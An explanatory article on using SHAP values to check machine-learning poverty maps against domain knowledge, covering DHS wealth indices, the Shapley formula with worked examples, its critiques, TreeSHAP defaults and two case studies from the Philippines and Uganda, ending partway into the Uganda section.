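# Checking a poverty model's SHAP values against domain knowledge, and where the check misleads

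## Wealth-prediction models and the claims a check is meant to support

Poverty mapping is the estimation of living standards for each village, district or grid square of a country. Governments and aid agencies use the maps to decide where help should go. Many of the maps now come from machine-learning models. Researchers train a model on places covered by a household survey, using data that satellites, phone networks and online maps record everywhere, and then apply it to places without a survey. To check the model, they often compute SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs, and ask whether the inputs with the largest shares make socioeconomic sense. If bright lights at night raise predicted wealth and remoteness lowers it, the model looks trustworthy. How strongly this agreement supports a claim about the model depends on the model's inputs and on the claim itself.

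### Surveys, clusters and the wealth index

Surveys remain the direct evidence on living standards, but there are too few of them. Most of the models discussed here learn from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that ran in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries. An annual DHS in a single country costs US$1.5 to 2 million, according to *Poverty Mapping*, a review of the field by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026). Full surveys of household spending appear only about once every seven years in low-income countries (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, in the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*). US funding cuts ended the DHS Program in January 2025 and disrupted about 60 planned surveys, Abdel Ghany (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament in *Written evidence*. Emergency grants keep the archive open, and surveys going in fewer than 15 countries, until mid-2028.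 Models trained on ageing surveys will probably have to stay in use for longer than planned.

DHS teams first draw a sample of small census areas, called survey clusters, and then interview 20 to 30 households in each. A cluster is typically a village or a city block with 100 to 300 households. All its households share one published map coordinate, which is deliberately inaccurate to keep anyone from tracing survey answers, or the result of an HIV test, back to a household. *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy* (Burgert, Colston and colleagues, 2013) describes how staff move the point from the cluster's centre in a random direction and by a random distance, up to 2 km in towns and up to 5 km in the countryside. For one rural cluster in a hundred, the limit is 10 km. The average shift is about 1 km for urban clusters and 2.5 km for rural ones.

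A modeller therefore cannot measure brightness in the village itself, only around a point some distance away. Modellers usually respond by covering a wide area. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026), which covers 42,993 clusters in 34 African countries, uses images 6 km on a side for this reason.

The quantity to predict is a wealth index. DHS interviewers do not add up what a household earns or spends. They record whether it owns a television, a bicycle or a car, what the floor consists of, where the water comes from and what kind of toilet there is, as The DHS Program's *wealth index* page explains. Principal components analysis then turns the answers into one number. Write zᵢⱼ for household i's answer on item j, after subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation. The household's score is a weighted sum over the p items:

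sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₚzᵢₚ

The method chooses the weights that spread households' scores as widely as possible, subject to the squared weights adding up to one. The resulting weighted sum is the first principal component. If televisions, refrigerators and flush toilets tend to turn up in the same houses, they get large weights of the same sign. An item that has little to do with the others gets a weight near zero. The calculation uses no measure of money, and researchers call the result wealth because of the items that get large weights.

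Modellers then average the household scores over each cluster. *SustainBench* (2021), a public collection of test data, contains these averages for almost 87,000 clusters in 48 countries. The median cluster has only 22 households, so the target itself contains sampling noise. Several recent models use the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them. Researchers can use it to compare countries and years. *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (2025) lists electricity among the index's components, so the index overlaps with the night-time light that satellites record.

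A low wealth index differs from poverty in the usual monetary sense. The World Bank's *Poverty* page counts 811 million people in extreme poverty in 2026, defined as living on less than $3 a day. Assets accumulate over years and change slowly, so they are a steadier guide to long-run well-being than spending is, but a bad guide in a crisis. Poverty in Afghanistan rose from 38.3% to 54.5% between 2011/12 and 2016/17, but Yoshida and his co-authors found that models relying on slow-moving indicators such as housing and assets estimated the later figure at only 34% to 43%.

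The two measures also rank places differently. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) compares a first-principal-component index with official estimates of consumption poverty in 331 divisions of Sri Lanka. The rankings correlated at 0.649, although both drew on census data. Even without any model error, the index missed nearly a third of the divisions in the consumption-poor group. A model can therefore predict a wealth index very well and still identify consumption-poor divisions no better than the index does.

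### From features to a prediction

The inputs to the model are its features. For Sierra Leone and Uganda, Espín-Noboa, Kertész and Karsai (2023), in *Interpreting wealth distribution via poverty map inference using multimodal data*, gathered 173 of them for each cluster:

- 54 counts and distances from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, such as the number of cash machines or the distance to the nearest road
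- 37 counts of Facebook users with particular characteristics
- 36 statistics of nighttime light
- 27 measures of people's movements
- nine measures of population and nine of mobile phone antennas
- a marker for urban or rural

Other studies add the greenness of vegetation, surface temperature and rainfall, or phone companies' records of calls.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues also had 784 features that a neural network had extracted from daytime satellite photographs. Nobody has prior beliefs about how any one of these should relate to wealth. A check against domain knowledge needs features that people can name, so it suits only some of the models in the field. It doesn't suit the model described in *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), for example, which predicts wealth directly from satellite images.

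When the inputs are named features, the model is usually a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts places by yes-or-no questions, such as whether mean nighttime light is above some threshold and, if so, whether there is a main road within 2 km. Each chain of answers leads to a group of training clusters, and the tree predicts that group's average wealth index for any new place with the same answers. The training algorithm chooses each question by picking the feature and threshold that most reduce the squared error at that step.

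One tree is crude, and a slightly different sample of clusters can produce a very different one. A random forest averages several hundred trees. Each grows on a random resample of the clusters, with only a random subset of the features on offer at every split. Boosted trees grow one after another instead. Each new tree h fits the errors that the running total F has left, and the algorithm adds a small fraction η of it:

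F_new(x) = F_old(x) + η·h(x)

Espín-Noboa and colleagues used CatBoost, one such boosting program. Tan and colleagues place random forests among the models that are often easier to interpret. That is fair for the inputs, which a person can name, but much less true of how the model gets from inputs to a prediction, which involves hundreds of trees and thousands of thresholds. Researchers turn to SHAP for help in interpreting that step.

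The standard measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the wealth index that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the surveyed wealth index of cluster i, ŷᵢ is its predicted value and ȳ is the average surveyed index over all clusters. A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts the average everywhere scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. Some papers instead report the squared correlation between prediction and survey, under a nearly identical symbol. That score can be higher, because predictions that are all exactly ten points too high still correlate perfectly with the survey.

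Trees can come close to memorising their training data, so the score that matters is the one on held-out clusters, which are not used in training. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the clusters into ten groups, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. The score depends heavily on what is held out. Tan and colleagues cite a random forest for Bangladesh that reached an R² of 0.70 on held-out clusters in Bangladesh and 0.61 in another country. For a set of models of consumption-based poverty in southern and eastern Africa, R² fell from 0.72–0.78 to 0.40–0.54 when the models predicted a country outside the training data. The same review reports that a model covering 59 countries explained on average 55% of the variation in wealth between clusters, but that changes in wealth over time were much harder to predict.

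### What people already believe about rich and poor places

Domain knowledge in this setting comes down mostly to the expectation that brighter, denser and better-connected places are richer. The belief about light has the longest record. Tan and colleagues trace it to a 1997 comparison of 21 countries, in which the lit area rose with population, income per head and electricity use. A later study of 37 African countries found that average brightness also followed asset wealth from region to region. Economists tend to write the relation with light as the symptom:

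x = βy + ε

In this equation, x is the growth of light, y is the growth of income, β is the strength of the link and ε is everything else that alters the measured brightness, including gas flares, rules on street lighting and sensor saturation over city centres. A poverty model uses the relation in reverse, estimating living standards from light, so ε also affects its estimates. In Sweden, light was a fairly good guide to the density of people and firms but a weaker one to wages. At the poor end, villages without detectable light all read zero, however much they differ in wealth.

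Density also tends to track wealth. In every country that *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) covers, urban areas are on average richer than rural ones. Slums are the obvious exception, since they are crowded and poor, and they may lie next to a wealthy district. The strength of the relationship also varies by country. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found that population was the best single source of features in Sierra Leone, while nighttime light was the best in Uganda. Someone who expected nighttime light to be the top driver would therefore have been wrong in Sierra Leone.

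The belief about connection rests partly on who owns a phone. Tan and colleagues cite research in Rwanda that found mobile phone users were substantially wealthier and better educated than the general population. Espín-Noboa and colleagues similarly expect areas with more smartphone and tablet owners to have wealthier users, and poorer areas to be farther from the nearest infrastructure. However, the data behind these features are incomplete. One operator's records cover only its own customers. Volunteers map popular places more thoroughly than obscure ones, so an area that shows no shops on OpenStreetMap may have shops that nobody has mapped.

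Expectations about how vegetation and surface temperature relate to wealth are even less definite, because green land can be farmland, forest or a rich suburb, and a hot surface can be desert or the concrete of a prosperous city.

### Three things that "the drivers make sense" can mean

Practitioners have good reason to want domain knowledge used in judging these models. Fernandez, a data scientist at the World Bank, advises teams that estimate poverty during a shock to weigh economic intuition and country context as well as validation scores when choosing a model. Tan and colleagues object that current research has put predictive performance first, while the importance of features and "their mechanistic links to poverty determinants remain poorly understood". They want decision-makers to know why a model marks a place as poor, and how reliable the result is. A model can meet one of these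 demands and fail another, but the remark that its drivers make sense could mean that it meets any of them.

The check may be meant to show that the explanation describes the model correctly. Suppose SHAP values attribute four points of one village's predicted wealth index to nighttime light. The claim is then that light contributed that much in the model's calculation. This property, called faithfulness, concerns only the calculation, so a faithful explanation of a bad model would show the bad drivers that the model used.

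The remark may also mean that the model relies on sound signals and will keep working in places without a survey. An unsound signal can be as mundane as the logo and copyright line on Google's satellite photographs, which Espín-Noboa and colleagues removed before training "to prevent erroneous generalizations". If the lettering had happened to vary with wealth in their two countries, a model could have used it, scored well on held-out clusters there, and failed in another country.

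Or the remark may mean that the features reveal something true about poverty itself, so that a minister could use the list of drivers to decide what to build. This is the most ambitious reading, and the model alone cannot support it. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (2026), a study of aid projects that takes its wealth figures from a satellite model, states that the model "does not itself identify causal effects". Finding such effects requires a different study design. In a study described by Tan and colleagues, researchers tested whether electricity made communities in Uganda richer. They trained a wealth model on daytime images, leaving out nighttime lights, and compared the communities that joined the grid in 2011–2012 with an estimate of how they would have fared without it. By 2016 the connection had raised their asset wealth by 0.15 standard deviations. If the features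 had included nighttime lights, a new power line could have raised predicted wealth just by making the area brighter at night.

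## How SHAP divides one wealth prediction among its features

All three claims start from the SHAP values of the model's features. These values are based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among members who contribute unequally. Several researchers had applied his method to statistical models before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought these uses together under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

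### The formula and a worked example

In this game the players are the features, and the payoff is the model's prediction for one place. A coalition is any set S of features whose values the calculation treats as known. The value function v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S are fixed at the place's values and all the others vary. The baseline is v(∅), where no features are known, and when all features are known, v equals the model's prediction for that place.

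A feature contributes to a coalition by changing this average when it joins: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The size of the change usually depends on which features joined earlier, so the method goes through every possible order of joining and takes the mean. For M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that lack feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of the M! possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

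An invented model has two features, nighttime lights and 4G use, each either low or high. The features are independent, and each is low as often as it is high. The model predicts a wealth index of 20 where both are low, 50 where only lights are high, 40 where only 4G use is high, and 90 where both are high. The baseline is the mean of these four predictions, 50.

Now consider a place where both are high. Its prediction of 90 is 40 points above the baseline, and SHAP has to divide the 40. The calculation needs four averages:

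- v(∅) = 50
- v(lights) = (50 + 90) / 2 = 70, because 4G use may be low or high
- v(4G) = (40 + 90) / 2 = 65, because lights may be low or high
- v(lights, 4G) = 90

If lights join first, they raise the average from 50 to 70 and get 20 points, and 4G use then gets the 20 points from 70 to 90. If 4G use joins first, it gets 15 points and lights get 25. Averaging the two orders gives lights (20 + 25) / 2 = 22.5 and 4G use (20 + 15) / 2 = 17.5, which add up to 40. The same steps for the other kinds of place give:

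| Lights | 4G use | Prediction | SHAP value of lights | SHAP value of 4G use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 20 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| high | low | 50 | +17.5 | −17.5 |
| low | high | 40 | −22.5 | +12.5 |
| high | high | 90 | +22.5 | +17.5 |

SHAP "removes" 4G use by averaging the finished model's predictions over low and high 4G use, without retraining the model. Descriptions of the method often get this wrong. For example, *Interpretable Poverty Mapping using Social Media Data, Satellite Images, and Geospatial Information* (Ledesma, Garonita and colleagues, 2020) explains a SHAP value as a difference between predictions from models trained with and without the feature. That explanation fits an older method, Shapley regression values, which Lundberg and Lee describe separately. The two procedures can lead to different conclusions. A model retrained without lights might rely on road density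 instead and lose hardly any accuracy. This would show that the data contain a substitute for lights, but not how much the original model relied on them.

Averaging over other values requires deciding which values to use. Conditional SHAP accounts for how the missing features vary with the known ones, while marginal SHAP does not. In the invented example the features are independent, so both versions give 22.5 and 17.5.

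### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for Shapley's formula is that it alone satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, a feature's value is the sum of its values in the two.

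Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, including one they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's value must not fall. Some older measures lack this property. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small trees that predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough. In the first tree, the risk score is 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The second tree adds 10 points for any cough. An older method, which assigns credit in the order of the tree's splits, gives cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, even though cough matters more there. The SHAP value of cough rises from 30 to 35.

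The Shapley axioms determine a unique division only for a given value function. Marginal and conditional SHAP use different value functions, so they can divide the same prediction differently while each satisfies the axioms with its own.

Additivity is also a more questionable requirement than it looks. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that other ways of dividing the payoff meet the remaining requirements, and that game theorists have defended additivity mainly as mathematically convenient. For a linear model with independent features, the formula gives βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average, which is probably what most people would expect. It is less obvious how to divide an interaction. The invented model gives every place 20 points, adds 30 for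 lights and 20 for 4G use, and adds a bonus of 20 for having both. The SHAP values split the bonus evenly, so it accounts for 7.5 points of each feature's value. An even split is a reasonable convention, but the model doesn't determine how the bonus should be divided.

The axioms guarantee that the shares add up and follow fixed rules, however accurate or inaccurate the model is, because none of the axioms involves the surveyed wealth index.

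### The objection from irrelevant features

The computer scientists Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that SHAP values can rank features wrongly even when they are computed exactly. They judge the rankings against a logical definition of relevance. A set of a place's features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one feature would break this guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

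*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a counterexample, rescaled here to a wealth index. Bright places get a prediction of 50 whatever their 4G use. Dark places get 20 if 4G use is low and 60 if it is high. All four combinations are equally common, so the baseline is 45. In a bright place with high 4G use, brightness alone guarantees the prediction of 50, which makes lights relevant and 4G use irrelevant. But the average prediction is 50 for bright places, v(lights), and 55 for places with high 4G use, v(4G). Lights add 5 points if they join first and subtract 5 if they join second, so their SHAP value is 0. 4G use adds 10 points if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 5, and the irrelevant feature gets credit for the whole difference from the baseline.

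In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less common for a single prediction, since each function has 16 inputs. There were 105,184 such cases among 1,048,544 inputs, or about one for every ten inputs. An irrelevant feature had the largest SHAP value in only 1.9% of the functions.

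One reply is that relevance concerns what would guarantee this prediction, whereas a SHAP value concerns how the prediction comes to differ from the average. In the counterexample, 4G use changes the model's output in dark places, so learning that it is high shifts the expected prediction from 45 to 55. This violates no axiom, because the dummy axiom covers only features that make no difference to any coalition. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reject this reply. If a feature that determines the prediction can score zero, they see no way to interpret the scores that would not mislead a decision-maker. They also prove that irrelevant features never appear in a smallest set of changes that would alter the prediction. The reply defends the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify the common practice of taking a SHAP value of zero as proof that the model ignored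 the feature.

Another reply is that the counterexamples are only toy examples. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and they add evidence from two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging ripeness. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases for the diagnostic tree and in 82 of 486 for the ripeness tree. However, they treated every combination of feature values as equally common, which is unrealistic for villages. It is also unclear how the rates would carry over to a wealth model. In a forest of several hundred trees, most features can move the prediction by a fraction of a point, so if every change counts, most features are relevant. For numerical predictions, Létoffé and colleagues define relevance so that changes below a chosen tolerance don't count. A feature could then be relevant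 at a tolerance of half a point but irrelevant at a tolerance of five points.

In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) now argue for keeping Shapley values and redefining the SHAP scores. Létoffé and colleagues use a value function that is 1 if a coalition is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the counterexample, this gives lights a score of 1 and 4G use a score of 0. The researchers compared the new scores with ordinary SHAP values on ten data tables and a set of handwritten digits, measuring how well the top-five rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for the easiest table. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), other groups have also proposed replacements, including indices of voting power.

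The redefined scores have a serious drawback for a domain-knowledge check because they are never negative, so they cannot show whether bright lights raise or lower predicted wealth. Some researchers have suggested that domain experts should confirm the quality of SHAP results, but Létoffé and colleagues call this error-prone for complex models.

### TreeSHAP and the defaults of current software

Two features form four coalitions, but the 173 named features that Espín-Noboa and colleagues collected form 2¹⁷³, or roughly 10⁵², which is too many for any computer to go through one by one. For models built from decision trees, Tree SHAP, a method Lundberg and colleagues developed in 2018, avoids having to do so.

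Additivity lets the algorithm treat each tree separately and combine the results afterwards. To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm starts at the top. Where the tree splits on a feature in S, it follows the branch that the place would take. Where the tree splits on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training clusters that went down it. The weighted average of the predictions at the ends of the branches is v(S). If the tree in the invented example splits on lights and then on 4G use, and only 4G use is known, each branch for lights gets half the weight and the result is (40 + 90) / 2 = 65, as before.

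Repeating this for every coalition would still take far too long. TreeSHAP sends all coalitions down the tree together and records what proportion of the coalitions of each size reach each branch. It needs the sizes because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them. This works because the prediction at the end of a branch depends only on the few features along it. For T trees with at most L end points and a maximum depth of D, the running time grows with T·L·D² rather than T·L·2ᴹ. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features. The result is exact for the chosen value function, so it has no sampling error.

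The value function the software uses depends on what the analyst gives it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TreeExplainer program, which by default weighted branches by training counts. According to SHAP's current documentation, the default since version 0.47 has been a setting called "auto". With this setting, if the analyst supplies a background dataset, meaning a set of reference places, the program computes marginal SHAP by filling in missing features from those places. If the analyst supplies only the model, the program uses the training counts. Another package, shapiq, uses the training counts by default. Two analysts can therefore get different SHAP values from the same model without changing any settings, and if a paper mentions only SHAP, readers can't tell which value function was used.

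The background data also affect the baseline. If all the reference places are towns, the baseline is the average prediction for towns, and a village that is prosperous by rural standards may get mostly negative values. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen reference places. By default, the program also tests whether the values add up to the model's output. This is called an additivity check, although it tests the efficiency axiom. Passing it shows that the sum is right, but not that the program divided it sensibly.

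SHAP values for a model that predicts a wealth index are in index points. For a model that classifies places as poor or non-poor, some programs return SHAP values in log odds by default, so a value of 0.5 means a change of 0.5 in the log odds, not half a percentage point or half an index point.

### Reading the plots

Researchers rarely print tables of SHAP values. They use four kinds of plot, and each is easy to misread.

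The single-prediction plot starts at the baseline and adds a bar or arrow for each feature until it reaches the prediction for one place. For the place with high lights and high 4G use, it would run from 50 through +22.5 and +17.5 to 90. The reader may conclude that, under the chosen value function, lights account for 22.5 points of this prediction compared with the average over the reference places. If lights were low and 4G use stayed high, the prediction would fall by 50, from 90 to 40. The bar for lights is smaller than this fall because it averages over coalitions, and in half the orders 4G use is still unknown when lights are added. A prediction at the baseline can also have large bars that cancel, as for the place with high lights and low 4G use, where they are +17.5 and −17.5.

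The summary plot shows all places at once. Each feature has a row, and each place is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low value of the feature to red for a high one. In the invented example, the row for lights would have blue dots at −22.5 and −17.5 and red dots at +17.5 and +22.5. Brighter places get higher contributions from lights, and the spread of the dots shows how widely the contributions vary. In a model of mortality among US adults, Lundberg and colleagues found a long tail for systolic blood pressure, which had a large impact for only a minority of people. The SHAP values describe only the model's output, so the colours do not show how a feature correlates with wealth, though Ledesma and colleagues caption their own plot that way.

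To rank features, researchers average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over places. Lights score (17.5 + 17.5 + 22.5 + 22.5) / 4 = 20 and 4G use scores 15, so lights rank first. The ranking shows which features move this model's predictions most, on average, in this set of places. It doesn't show direction, because the absolute values discard the signs. A feature near the bottom can still have a large effect in a few places, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose that a marker for a mining town adds 30 points to the prediction, independently of everything else, and that 1% of places are mining towns. Its SHAP value is +29.7 in those towns and −0.3 elsewhere, so its mean absolute value is only about 0.6. A feature that shifts every prediction up or down by one point would rank higher, though it would matter far less to anyone mapping mining towns.

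The dependence plot is the one to use for checking the shape of a relationship. It places a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, with one dot per place. It shows whether the contribution of lights rises steadily, jumps at some threshold or levels off in bright cities. Vertical spread at a given brightness is a sign that lights interact with other features, at least when the features are independent. In the invented example, the SHAP value of lights in bright places is +17.5 where 4G use is low and +22.5 where it is high. Lundberg and colleagues also define interaction values, which separate a feature's main effect from its interactions. Here the main effect of lights is +20 in both kinds of bright place, and the interaction with 4G use subtracts or adds 2.5 points. Blood pressure shows a similar spread in their mortality model, and colouring the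 dots by age revealed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

In a dependence plot, a SHAP value of zero means that the feature doesn't move the prediction from the baseline. For a linear model with independent features, the formula βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) puts the zero crossing for light at the average brightness of the reference places, even though an extra unit of light adds the same amount to the prediction everywhere. A brighter set of reference places would move the crossing to the right without changing the slope. A common mistake is to treat the crossing as a threshold beyond which light begins to raise predicted wealth. An analyst comparing the plot with domain knowledge should therefore look at the slope and the bends, and not read much into where the values change sign.

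## How two poverty studies compared SHAP values with expectations

An analyst can use the plots to compare the SHAP values with what people already believe about rich and poor places. Many researchers want this check because they want governments and aid agencies to use the maps. Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*, write that policymakers can be "understandably reluctant to trust" predictions that a neural network makes from raw images. They know of no data on this reluctance and base this claim on their own experience "on multiple continents over many years".

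Watmough, Brockington and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on the interpretability of poverty maps derived from Earth Observation*, also warn that models working from raw imagery make predictions that look highly accurate but are often flawed in a specific local context. They want models to use interpretable features with a direct link to local conditions. The University of Edinburgh's summary of their article, *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*, lists candidates such as road quality, building materials, crop health and flood risk. Watmough and his co-authors also want to draw on the expertise of local users, which they think could make predictions easier to understand and to transfer to places with little training data. However, such models often need local expertise and are hard to apply over large areas. But a map may influence how millions of dollars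 are spent, and "if no one can explain why the map looks the way it does", many people will not feel comfortable using it.

Officials may adopt a map because they understand it, whether or not anyone has found a mistake in it. But the hope that local experts will catch flawed predictions depends on a check that can expose flaws. Tan and colleagues share that hope when they warn that an opaque model may conceal errors or biases.

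### The check as a procedure

Hall, Ohlsson and Rögnvaldsson (2022), in *Satellite Image and Machine Learning based Knowledge Extraction*, reviewed 30 papers that predict poverty or development indicators from satellite data. They asked whether the researchers had checked that the finished model follows known or expected relationships, the simplest example being that a development index should have positive values. Papers with named features commonly used domain knowledge to choose the features, but few papers used it for anything else. Hall and colleagues describe one paper as exceptional because it tested an expected relationship. Its researchers checked whether a method that predicts wealth well can also predict indicators that might go with wealth, such as child weight and access to water, and found these harder to predict.

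Applied to SHAP values, the check has four steps:

1. Choose the expectations. For each feature, decide whether a higher value should raise or lower the predicted wealth index, roughly what shape the relationship should have, and which features should matter most.
2. Read the sign from the summary plot, the shape from the dependence plots and the rank from the mean absolute SHAP values.
3. Compare each reading with its expectation.
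4. Give a verdict on the model.

An analyst might expect brighter places to be richer and lights to matter more than 4G use. In the invented model, the SHAP values match both the expected sign and the expected rank. The analyst can't test the shape, because each feature has only two levels.

With real data, most of the difficulty lies in the first step, setting expectations, because the right ones can differ within a country as well as between countries. Development Asia's *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis* compares two Indonesian provinces. Models that rely on nighttime lights and built-up area can work well in urban, industrial Banten, but models for East Java, which has more farming, may need measures of vegetation or slope. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2025), in *Informing Public Policy with Machine Learning*, found a similar split in Sri Lanka. Nationally,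 the crucial features were nighttime light, population density, travel time to major cities and elevation. Temperature and vegetation played a significant role in rural areas, as did features from mobile phone records in urban areas.

Analysts can disagree even about the expected sign of a relationship. People usually believe that denser places are richer, but Algama and colleagues built a simple comparison ranking on the assumption that denser divisions are poorer. Given the same plot for population density, analysts with these opposing expectations would disagree about whether it matched domain knowledge, and both could cite real places in support.

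Feature ranks also need careful interpretation. Light was one of the most important features in the Sri Lankan models, but ranking divisions by light alone found the poorest ones about as well as random guessing. The models found more than twice as many of the poorest divisions as the better of two simple rankings, one by light and one by density. A feature can rank high because it separates rich places from middling ones or because it is useful in combination with other features, and the rank doesn't show which.

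Analysts could ask people for their expectations before training a model. Sarmadi, Wahab and colleagues (2024), in *Human bias and CNNs’ superior insights in satellite based poverty mapping*, had human experts rank survey clusters in Tanzania from high-resolution satellite images, and then used expert-defined features in a machine-learning model. Such a procedure records expectations before anyone sees a SHAP plot. In the two 2020 studies below, the expectations appear only in the discussion of the results, next to the SHAP values they are supposed to test.

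### The Philippines: 4G users, supermarkets and schools with water

Ledesma and colleagues worked at the company Thinking Machines with funding from the United Nations Development Programme. Their intended users were organisations in Zero Extreme Poverty 2030, a movement that aims to lift one million Filipino families out of extreme poverty. They took the wealth index from the 2017 DHS, which covered 27,496 households in 1,249 clusters, and collected features from within 2 km of each urban cluster and 5 km of each rural one.

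The features came from three kinds of sources. Facebook's advertising system provided approximate numbers of users with 2G, 3G or 4G connections, with Apple devices, or with a preference for more expensive goods. Satellites measured nighttime light, surface temperature and vegetation. The third group included OpenStreetMap data on shops, banks and restaurants, official hospital data, and school data from an education monitoring initiative.

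The researchers tested five kinds of model with five-fold cross-validation. A random forest did best, with an R² of 0.66. When trained on a single source, it reached 0.59 with satellite data, 0.55 with Facebook data and 0.49 with map data. Earlier studies of the Philippines had reached 0.63, so the gain in accuracy was small. The main attraction was that people can name the features, and the researchers promise explanations that "can easily be understood by non-technical decision makers".

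The three features with the greatest impact on the predictions were nighttime light, the share of 4G users and the share of public schools with access to water. The discussion gives these readings and reasons:

| Feature | Places with higher values | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Nighttime light | Richer | Cities are brighter than the countryside |
| Share of 4G users | Richer | 4G costs significantly more than 2G or 3G |
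| Supermarkets and similar establishments | Richer | They concentrate in wealthier areas such as cities |
| Surface temperature | Richer | Cities are warmer than the countryside |
| Share of public schools with water | Not discussed | None |

Ledesma and colleagues conclude that their results "generally agree with domain knowledge" about conditions in the country and with other studies of poverty. This is a fair description of the signs for the four features they give reasons for. In their discussion, however, they don't compare shapes with expectations, and they report which features ranked highest without saying which ones should have.

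The domain knowledge is also less specific to the Philippines than the verdict suggests. For the cost of 4G, the paper cites a study of mobile broadband in sub-Saharan Africa and an article on the gap in 4G availability between urban and rural parts of the Philippines. For supermarkets, it cites a 1998 article on rural America. These relationships may well hold in the Philippines, but the article on 4G availability suggests a different reason for the match. A cluster may have few 4G users because residents can't afford the service or because no operator offers it there. The SHAP value would be positive for well-connected clusters in both cases, so the match doesn't show that cost is the reason.

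The schools feature is more troubling, because it is one of the top three and has no explanation. In the results it is the proportion of public schools with access to water, but the conclusion calls it the "presence of public schools", which is a different quantity. A village whose only school has water would score 100% on the first measure, while a city with 20 schools, half of them with water, would score 50% despite having far more schools. Someone who read only the conclusion might infer that places with more schools are richer, but this feature doesn't measure how many schools a place has.

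One plausible reason is that schools with water are probably more common where households also have good water supplies, and DHS teams use a household's water source as one of the items in the wealth index. If so, the feature works partly because it measures a component of the target. It would be a sensible input to a prediction but would offer little insight into why some places are poor. The paper doesn't discuss this or any other reason, and it doesn't explain what value a cluster gets if it has no public school nearby.

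A similar gap appears in the researchers' example of how to explain a single prediction, which uses a cluster in Marikina City. The cluster's mean nighttime light and percentage of 3G users both pushed its predicted index above the average prediction of 4,718, while the variance of its nighttime light pulled it down slightly. On the same page, the researchers describe 3G as a low-quality connection and treat 4G as the sign of wealth, so the example seems at first to contradict the domain knowledge.

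The positive SHAP value for 3G in Marikina may not conflict with the researchers' account. It means that this cluster's percentage of 3G users, whether high or low, raised predicted wealth relative to the baseline, not that more 3G use raises predicted wealth. If most users in Marikina had already moved to 4G, the percentage of 3G users could be low, and a positive SHAP value would fit the account. If the percentage was high, the result conflicts with the account, unless the alternative to 3G in many other places was 2G, since 3G could then be a sign of relative wealth. In their discussion, the researchers don't say whether the percentage was high or low, and they pass over the apparent conflict, as writers often do with odd results when most of the others look right.

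Ledesma and colleagues are more careful about what the features mean for policy. They warn that the Facebook and OpenStreetMap data are incomplete and possibly unrepresentative, urge caution in interpreting the values and "advise against making causal claims". They also describe interpretable maps as essential for designing targeted programmes, which fits with these warnings if officials use the map to decide where to work, but is harder to reconcile with them if officials treat the list of features as advice on what to provide.

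### Uganda: trucks, boats and a fallible detector

Ayush and colleagues tried to get named features from the images. They predicted average consumption per person in 320 survey clusters in Uganda, using a household survey from 2011–2012. The paper calls this outcome a "poverty score", but it measures spending and is not a wealth index. A higher score means people consume more, so a feature with a positive SHAP value makes a place look better off, not poorer as the name suggests.

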